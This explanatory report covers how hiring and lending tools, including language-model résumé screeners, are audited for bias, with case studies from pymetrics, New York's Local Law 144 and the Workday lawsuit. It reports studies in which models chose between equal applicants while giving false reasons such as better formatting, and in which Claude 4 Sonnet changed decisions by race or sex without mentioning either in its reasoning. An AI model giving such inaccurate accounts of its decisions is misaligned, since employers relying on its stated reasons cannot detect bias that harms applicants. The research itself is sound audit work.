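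| Method | Estimated gap if the lender goes by district | Estimated gap if the lender goes by race |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | 20 points | 7 points |
| Weighting by probability | 12 points | 4 points |
| Straight line through the two districts | 33 points | 12 points |

Labelling everyone in the north as Black counts the whole difference between the districts as a racial gap. If the lender decides by race, the same labels mix White applicants into the "Black" group and shrink the gap. Weighting gives the right answer only when race makes no difference to the lender's decisions among people with the same estimated probability of being Black. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) derived these errors in general form, which explained why auditors who used the most likely label had often overestimated disparities.

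The last row of the table is part of a later correction. Approval rates in the example fall as the probability of being Black rises, and the auditor extends that trend in a straight line to 0% and 100%. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, showed that the true gap lies between the weighted and straight-line estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same probability of being Black, any difference by race must run in the same direction as the overall gap. Among people of the same race, any difference associated with that probability must also run in that direction. They estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

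McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed*, instead compared people with different surnames who live in the same place. In North Carolina's voter records, which include race, their method cut the error in estimates of party registration by race by up to 84%. The method assumes that surname has no effect on the outcome once race and address are known. This assumption is plausible for a credit model that never receives names, but it would have been false at St George's, where the program used surnames to score applicants.

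### What else a name signals, and which groups go untested

Matched-pair tests instead use names to make an invented applicant seem Black or White. A name can also suggest class. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to see names common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, as Black than names common among the children of less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha.

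The names that signal race most clearly may also signal a poorer background, so part of any gap may be due to class. With subtler names, the test may find no gap because the people or systems being tested didn't infer race from them. It helps to use many names for each group and to vary the class they suggest among both Black and White applicants.

Auditors test race and sex far more often than age or disability, partly because the rules require little else. New York's law covers only race and sex, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit tested only the required categories. Age is also hard to test with matched pairs. Older applicants usually have longer work histories, so changing only the date of birth produces an odd CV, and adding experience changes the qualifications too.

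Bias against disabled applicants is even harder to test for. US employers generally may not ask about disability before making a job offer, so they seldom have data to share on which applicants are disabled. Disability also covers conditions with little in common. A timed game may penalize someone with a motor impairment, while a video interview may penalize someone with a stammer, and an average across all disabled applicants could hide both effects.

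Groups quickly become small when race and sex are combined. New York's law requires results for these combinations, but auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If 3% of applicants are Native American and half of those are women, the audit has to report on Native Americans as a whole but can omit the separate results for women and men. Bommasani and colleagues could test such combinations in hundreds of positions only because they had millions of applications.

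## Hiring: sending matched applications to a language model

An auditor who can't get records of real applicants can invent some. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés under typically White or typically Black names. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names. The rate for White names was about 3.2 percentage points higher, or half as high again, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

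For the much larger experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. A Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Within one standard deviation of the average, the gap ranges from almost zero to 4 points. Men and women heard back at similar rates overall, but J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* notes that some firms favoured women and others favoured men.

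### Running the test

Researchers can run the same experiment with a language model in place of the recruiter, and the design also works for loan files and patient cases. Gao and colleagues wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The names came from the lists used in the two experiments on human employers.

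The researchers instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They kept the wording of this instruction the same throughout, because changing it could shift the answers more than changing the name. They submitted each applicant separately and turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so the same application should always get the same answer. After dropping incomplete records, they had 24,024 pairs for each model.

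Most pairs reveal nothing about the effect of a name, because both applicants get the same answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, this happened in 22,628 pairs. The other 1,396 pairs split. The model said yes to only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and to only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in selection rates is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

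McNemar's test measures whether such a lopsided split could be luck. If names made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would fall each way. Call the two counts b and c. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6.

Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers. By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about one time in 20, so a value as large as 185.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

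The two-sample z-test for selection rates is the wrong choice here because it ignores that the applicants are matched in pairs. Google's Gemma-4-31B selected only the White-named applicant in 193 pairs and only the Black-named one in 354, a gap of 0.67 percentage points in selection rates. The z-test gives about 1.5, which is not significant, while McNemar's test gives 46.8, which clearly is. Comparing applicants within pairs removes the variation between jobs and between qualifications, which would otherwise hide a small effect.

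Even so, an audit needs many pairs. If GPT-3.5-turbo had judged only 300, about 17 would have split, perhaps 12 to 5. McNemar's test would then give a statistic of 2.1, which is too low to rule out chance. Several pairs written for the same job also add less information than pairs written for different jobs, because they aren't independent. Gao and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly resampling whole job postings instead of single pairs, and their main conclusions held.

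The same gap in percentage points is also a larger relative difference when fewer applicants are selected. GPT-3.5-turbo selected 91% of applicants, so its gap of 2.12 points amounts to an impact ratio of about 0.98. In Boston and Chicago, where few applicants heard back, a gap of 3.2 points meant a ratio of about 0.67. Few employers would want a screener that passes nine applicants in ten, and the gap might be different with a stricter one.

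### A change of direction after 2023

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias and 13 of them for sex bias. The table shows half of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White applicants over Black applicants, or men over women, and a negative gap means the reverse.

| Model and release date | Only White-named applicant chosen | Only Black-named applicant chosen | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
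|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
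| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released after 2023, nine significantly favoured Black applicants over White applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Of the 12 later models tested for sex bias, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

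Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, when developers train a model to give answers people approve of. In their view, early models copied the bias in their training text, later ones overcorrected, and the newest may be settling near neutral. This explanation is plausible and fits OpenAI's models well, but they did not test it, and only one of the models they studied dates from before 2024. Model size may also matter. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant race gap.

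A name can affect a model's answers even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total, but these differences favored each group almost equally often. Particular names may affect the model's answers, or the answers may simply be unstable. An auditor can check by submitting the same application twice, since any difference between those answers can't be due to the name. The study doesn't explain why the model's answer was yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the instruction was the same.

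### Why other audits disagree

The best-known audit of this kind, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), found a strong preference for White names. It used three models that turn a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It scored each résumé by its similarity to the job description, rather than asking a model for a verdict.

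The researchers put 80 names on each of 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They took the most similar 10% of résumés and used a chi-square test to check whether either group's names appeared there more often than chance would explain. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), their later summary, reports that White-associated names appeared significantly more often in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. When the researchers compared Black men's names with White men's names, the White men's names appeared more often in every test.

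The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, not of applicants, and a test counts towards it if the lead is statistically significant, whatever its size. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses the data and reports that when one of the models, GritLM, screened accountants and auditors, the lead for White names was about 10%. For White and Black men ranked by GritLM, the average impact ratio was 0.763, with 55.41% of rankings below a four-fifths cutoff (0.8) and 20.72% below a two-thirds cutoff.

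The re-analysis divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group it belongs to. Some of the low ratios may therefore come from rankings that favoured Black men, and chance alone would keep the average below 1. To imitate the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. They also found that a name's frequency affected selection, so part of the White advantage may exist because the White names were more common.

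In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than White ones.

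The researchers also prompted the models to identify each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answer matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. This check is worth including in other audits because, without it, an auditor who finds no gap can't tell whether the model disregarded the applicant's race or failed to infer it.

In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues describe using five models to score about 361,000 invented résumés. They assigned qualifications at random instead of matching résumés in pairs, so that with this many résumés the groups would be equally qualified on average. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30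 lower.

With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants would average 0.04 on that scale and White applicants 0.11. An auditor who compared only those averages would see almost no racial gap and miss the penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues combine men and women in their race results, which could hide a similar pattern.

The small differences in score matter near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely.

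The researchers tested GPT-3.5 in all three of these studies of verdicts and ratings. It favoured White applicants and men in one, women and racial minorities in another, and women but not Black men in the third. They may have used different versions of it, but the age of a model can't explain all the disagreement.

The amount of bias measured depends partly on the context in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used simple instructions that included a warning against discrimination. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, one model's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always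 favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

The effect was hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no about jobs at Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and came back when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but removing it barely changed their size.

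Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and none of its stated reasoning mentioned either. An employer who reviews a model's written reasons may therefore fail to notice that the model is biased.

They had more success with changes inside the models. They compared the internal numbers a model produces for Black and White names, found the direction in which the two differ, and moved every case to the midpoint along that direction. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points. It also reduced the gap when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, which supports the view that the model was reacting to race and not just to the college. An employer can do this only with a model whose internal workings it can inspect.

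More recent evidence is more reassuring. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models published in July, found very little bias by race or sex. The bias stayed small when the researchers made the candidates weaker, made the instruction more casual and added language about cultural fit. They also ran a positive control, a test for a difference that ought to be there, and the models did distinguish better candidates from worse ones. The small gaps by race and sex were therefore not simply the result of the models failing to read the résumés.

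Some explanations for the disagreement have better support than others. Gao and colleagues changed only the model, so the choice of model clearly matters. Karvonen and Marks changed the surrounding text but kept the same model, so context matters too. Wilson and Caliskan's results could plausibly be due to measuring similarity instead of asking for a verdict, since training a model to give fair answers may do little to change its similarity scores. But none of these studies gave one model both tasks. An auditor should test the model, instruction and kind of document that the employer actually uses, because results for another combination may not carry over.

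### Whether the models choose the better applicant

The applicants in a matched pair are equally good by design, so a model that chose at random would pass the test. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs in which one applicant was better qualified. They generated résumés that met the requirements of real job advertisements, then made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. The model saw two résumés and could choose one or decline to choose.

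When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83% or 90% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini in 50% or 59%. When they differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. On real résumés from an online forum, the models' success rate was 9 percentage points lower on average.

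For most models, the great majority of failures were refusals to choose, which a recruiter can correct by reading both résumés. Llama-3.1-8B, however, chose the weaker applicant in 65% of its failures. It also had the most split pairs and the largest racial gap of the models that Gao and colleagues tested. A model that judges qualifications poorly may be easier to sway with irrelevant details, though one model is weak evidence for that.

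Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified applicants of different races and sexes, where the right response is to decline to choose. Most models chose someone anyway in more than 10% of pairs, and they sometimes gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. When the researchers removed the option to decline, the models tended to choose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

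An employer needs to test both whether a model picks the better applicant and whether it treats groups equally. A model can treat groups equally and still choose badly. It can also usually pick the better applicant but favour one group when applicants are closely matched, which may be common when hundreds of people with similar qualifications apply for the same job.

### Résumés that a model wrote

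Changing only the name also can't show whether a model prefers a certain way of writing. Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers may use the same models to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original without showing it the rest of the résumé.

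GPT-4o chose its own summary over the human-written one in about 99% of pairs. Some of that preference could be justified if the model writes more clearly, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. Afterwards, GPT-4o still chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%, a difference of 82 points. The difference for the other large models was between 67 and 79 points. These features measure quality only roughly, so the researchers also recruited people to judge some of the pairs. The models tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the original.

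Much of this apparent self-preference may be a general preference for machine-written prose. When choosing between two models' summaries, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over GPT-4o's by 12 points after the adjustment, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 18 points. With human judgments as the standard of quality, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant. A general preference would help any applicant who used a good language model, not only those who used the same one as the employer.

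To test how a model's preference for its own writing could affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues had a model choose four of ten résumés, five with human summaries and five with summaries it had written. They estimated that its own summaries had an advantage of between 23% and 60%, depending on the occupation, with the largest in sales and accounting. If some groups use these tools less, this preference would put them at a disadvantage that a test based on names would not detect.

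Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's preference for its own writing from 82 to 61 points and Llama-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote worked better for GPT-4o, reducing its preference to 30. But the small models had little preference for their own writing, and perhaps little ability to tell good summaries from bad. An employer who tried this would need to check that the extra votes weren't mostly random.

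### From a name test to a hiring decision

A matched-pair test measures the effect of the signal the auditor changes, but a model may infer race or sex from other parts of an application. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teachers' applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. Language models could still accurately infer the applicants' race and sex from the remaining text.

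Applications without names can still produce large disparities. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. For eight of the models, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group was below 0.8. The authors work for Eightfold, which sells its own hiring model, and report a ratio of 0.957 for it.

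These ratios compare real people, whose qualifications may differ. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.774, for Native Americans, and its ratio for Black candidates was 0.86. A name test could have found no bias in the same model, and both results could be correct.

Most of these audits also tested general-purpose models with instructions the researchers wrote. A commercial hiring tool may use the same model but add its own scoring rules, test results or cutoff. An and colleagues estimate that the bias they found could affect about 150,000 Black men in the United States, but they assume that employers across the country would use such a model, with a cutoff score of 80, for entry-level jobs.

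The final decision may also rest with a person. If a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 40% of equally qualified Black applicants, a recruiter who always follows it will reproduce the 10-point gap. A recruiter who follows it half the time, and otherwise selects both groups at the same rate, will reduce the gap to 5 points. A recruiter who shares the tool's bias could widen the gap.

People seem to follow biased advice. In a 2025 experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, cited by Castleman and colleagues, Wilson, Sim and colleagues concluded that biased recommendations from language models alter people's hiring decisions. Wilson and Caliskan warn that people tend to see automated decisions as objective and to trust them over conflicting human judgment. They also object that New York's audit law lets employers decide for themselves whether human involvement in a decision exempts a tool. To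 find out how much a recruiter corrects or adds to a tool's bias, an auditor needs both the tool's recommendation and the final decision for each applicant.

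## Hiring: analysing the recommendations of a tool in use

Bommasani and colleagues could count how many real people a hiring tool turned away, which tests with invented applicants can't show, because the vendor, pymetrics, gave them its records. Pymetrics had earlier paid for an audit of its code. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. No earlier study had followed one vendor's recommendations across many employers.

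Applicants played 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of a client's current employees from those of random people in its database. It used 555 models for the 1,746 positions. Each model scored applicants between 0 and 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its own publications, although some clients saw three or five bands instead of two. By this count, about 42% of applications received no recommendation. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so the researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection.

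The models received applicants' game results but not their names, so a test that changed only the name would have found no bias. Any disparity could be detected only in the models' recommendations for real applicants.

### Pooled and per-position results

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian, 56.8% of Hispanic and 58.3% of White applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. In an earlier paper, researchers at pymetrics had pooled the company's results and also found nothing that would call for scrutiny.

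The results for single positions look worse. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correction. Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. These shares are high partly because a gap reaches statistical significance more easily in a position with many applicants.

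Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
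| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The recommendations for each job fail the four-fifths rule, and z is about 3.1 in both, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The totals are equal because the gaps run in opposite directions, but the higher recommendation rate for Black applicants at the warehouse does not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

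Pooling can also produce a gap that no employer caused. Suppose the warehouse selects 80% of every group and the finance firm selects 20% of every group. If 150 White and 50 Black people apply to the warehouse, and 50 White and 150 Black people apply to the finance firm, then 130 of 200 White applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants are selected overall. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although each employer selects both groups at the same rate. An auditor with data on many jobs should therefore calculate the ratio for each job, even when the pooled ratio is low.

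If the tool had recommended Black applicants at the 82 positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have been recommended, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) showed adverse impact, with a shortfall of 29,320 applications. Four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, 17 against women and one against men.

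In computing and mathematical jobs, eight of 48 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with two of 64 in sales. But the impact ratio for all the computing and mathematical jobs together was 0.81, so an auditor who grouped positions by occupation would have passed them.

These results show disparities, and whether they amount to bias depends on whether the games measure something the jobs require. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a model that served the employer equally well with a smaller gap, which matters in a US lawsuit. The disparities may have arisen because the models learned from current staff, whose game results may reflect who the employer hired in the past, but the researchers didn't test this.

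The Stanford HAI summary goes further than the paper in two places. It says that 26% of Black applicants applied to the affected positions, but in the paper 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions. It also says that the tools "increase racial bias", but showing this would require knowing whom the same employers would have chosen without them. The paper doesn't make that comparison, and it cites conflicting research on whether hiring algorithms help or harm applicants whom recruiters tend to overlook.

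### Rejection from every position

Someone who applies to several employers might expect several separate judgments. Suppose three positions reject 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance of rejection from all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. For k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the formula is

P(rejected everywhere) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

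Bommasani and colleagues calculated this baseline from the positions people had actually applied to and compared it with the share of people who received no recommendation. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received none. If each position had the average rejection rate of 42% and decisions were independent, about 3% would receive none. Among people who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share exceeded it for every number of applications.

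About 84% of people in the data applied only once, and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people.

Some of the agreement between employers came from the way pymetrics worked. It stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at every employer using the tool. 42 models also served positions at more than one company, and an applicant to two positions that shared a model got the same score for both, but such cases were too rare to explain much of the overall result.

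For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large American companies between 2019 and 2021. People screened some of those applications and software probably screened others, but the companies are unlikely to have shared one vendor. Kline and colleagues seldom sent an identical résumé twice, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and other key traits as one applicant. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected if the companies had decided independently. Across all numbers of applications, the differences between observed and expected rates were no larger than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

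The comparison can't establish that, because real applicants vary in strength. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Suppose two employers use different vendors and decide independently, each rejecting 10% of strong applicants and 70% of weak ones. If half the applicants are strong, each employer rejects 40% overall, and the baseline predicts that 16% of applicants will be rejected by both. The actual figure is 25%, even without shared software, because 49% of the weak applicants and 1% of the strong ones are rejected by both.

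Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' ability and that this affects the finding. Because game results were reused, the vendor probably contributed something, but how much is unknown. Data on real people who applied to employers that use different vendors would help separate the two causes.

The records did allow an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models, as if they had applied for every job. This worked for 939 of them, and each was recommended by at least 52 models.

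Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that had also judged people with overlapping applications, an average of 145 models per person. People would need to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. Avoiding rejection at this stage would only get them a recruiter's attention.

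### How far the results carry

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, so the study almost certainly undercounts the people who applied to the affected positions. Bommasani and colleagues also expect that some positions they couldn't test would show adverse impact, though the share of positions showing it could be higher or lower than the study found.

The records are also global. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, over half gave none, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a convenient common standard for these positions, but US law would not apply to many of them.

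The standard cutoff of 0.5 could also have affected the results. A client that interviewed only people in the top fifth of scores would have had different selection rates, and its impact ratios might have been better or worse. The researchers couldn't see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

The data end in 2022, and another company bought pymetrics that August. Many employers now use language models that read CVs, and results for games may be of little use in judging them. Any vendor with scores, positions and group labels could still repeat the analysis.

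### What New York requires employers to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to make some of this evidence public. It requires the yearly bias audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Each audit must give the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. Employers must also tell candidates about the tools, and the city can fine those that don't comply, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

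The median is a poor substitute for an employer's real cutoff. Two groups may be equally likely to score in the top half while one of them rarely reaches the top 5%, and an employer with thousands of applicants may interview only that 5%. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law on audits, though a plaintiff may be able to use that figure as evidence.

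The city's instructions may also hide differences between jobs. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's example calculation appears to merge all the data a vendor has collected, across positions and even employers. An audit of the warehouse and the finance firm in the first example would then report a perfect ratio of 1.00.

Few employers publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. The researchers called the result null compliance because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that hasn't published the documents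 is breaking the law.

The city's inspectors have had the same difficulty. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, audited the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. A summary of the audit reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025) says that the department struggled most with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

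DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints. The department has promised to adopt most of his recommendations. Separately, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

The published audits are therefore a small, self-selected sample, and Gerchick and colleagues found problems in them, such as missing race data and randomly generated test scores. For both reasons, the audits are a weak basis for judging how hiring tools in general treat applicants. A single audit can still be informative if it covers the employer's own applicants and reports each job separately.

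### The case against Workday

Lawsuits can force a vendor to hand over records it would not otherwise publish. The most closely watched lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies that used it rejected more than 100 of his applications. Workday denies that its software is biased, and no court has found that it is.

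Mobley's first complaint failed because it didn't adequately explain why Workday should be liable when it wasn't the employer, or which practice had caused a disparity. He filed a new version in February 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed that year but rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, Workday was more than a supplier of neutral tools because employers had delegated part of their hiring to its software.

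The case grew in June 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California law on behalf of people outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had used the wrong procedure to add it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Workday's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that the company tests its products for harm to protected groups.

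On 16 May 2025, in the decision that attracted most attention, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a type of joint lawsuit that people must choose to join. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she explained that the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations at this stage, so the ruling was not a finding about the software. Its only consequence was that other applicants over 40 would receive notice of the case. Workday could ask her to break up the group later, when she would examine the evidence more closely.

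The order also shows that much about the tools was still unclear. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, which employers can switch on or off, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs allege that a second tool uses pymetrics and learns employers' existing preferences. Workday told the court that this tool only connects to other companies' products, but offered no evidence for this. Later in 2025, according to HR Dive, Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled its AI features, and the group was expanded to include people screened by two more features, Spotlight and Fetch.

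More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action as well, which could cover millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday filed one response opposing the class and another asking her to break up the group bringing the age claim. Both are due for a hearing on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments, on which Judge Lin has not ruled. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the case. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records contain no age data, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It adds that the plaintiffs said in sworn statements that they were rejected by, or got no response from, 112 employers that had turned on a disputed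 feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The missing age data are a serious problem for the claim, since nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing who is over 40, though graduation dates on CVs could give a rough estimate. The comparison of the two sets of employers is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. People who apply for many jobs will be rejected or ignored by employers in both sets, and a tool could still lower older applicants' chances from, say, 10% to 5% at the employers that use it. Only a comparison of success rates for older and younger applicants could show that effect.

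For the same reason, Mobley's record of rejections proves little by itself. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. Such people would exist even if the software were fair, and they are the most likely to sue. Some of Mobley's rejections came within hours, which suggests automation, but an employer's own rule about licences or work permits could reject applicants just as quickly.

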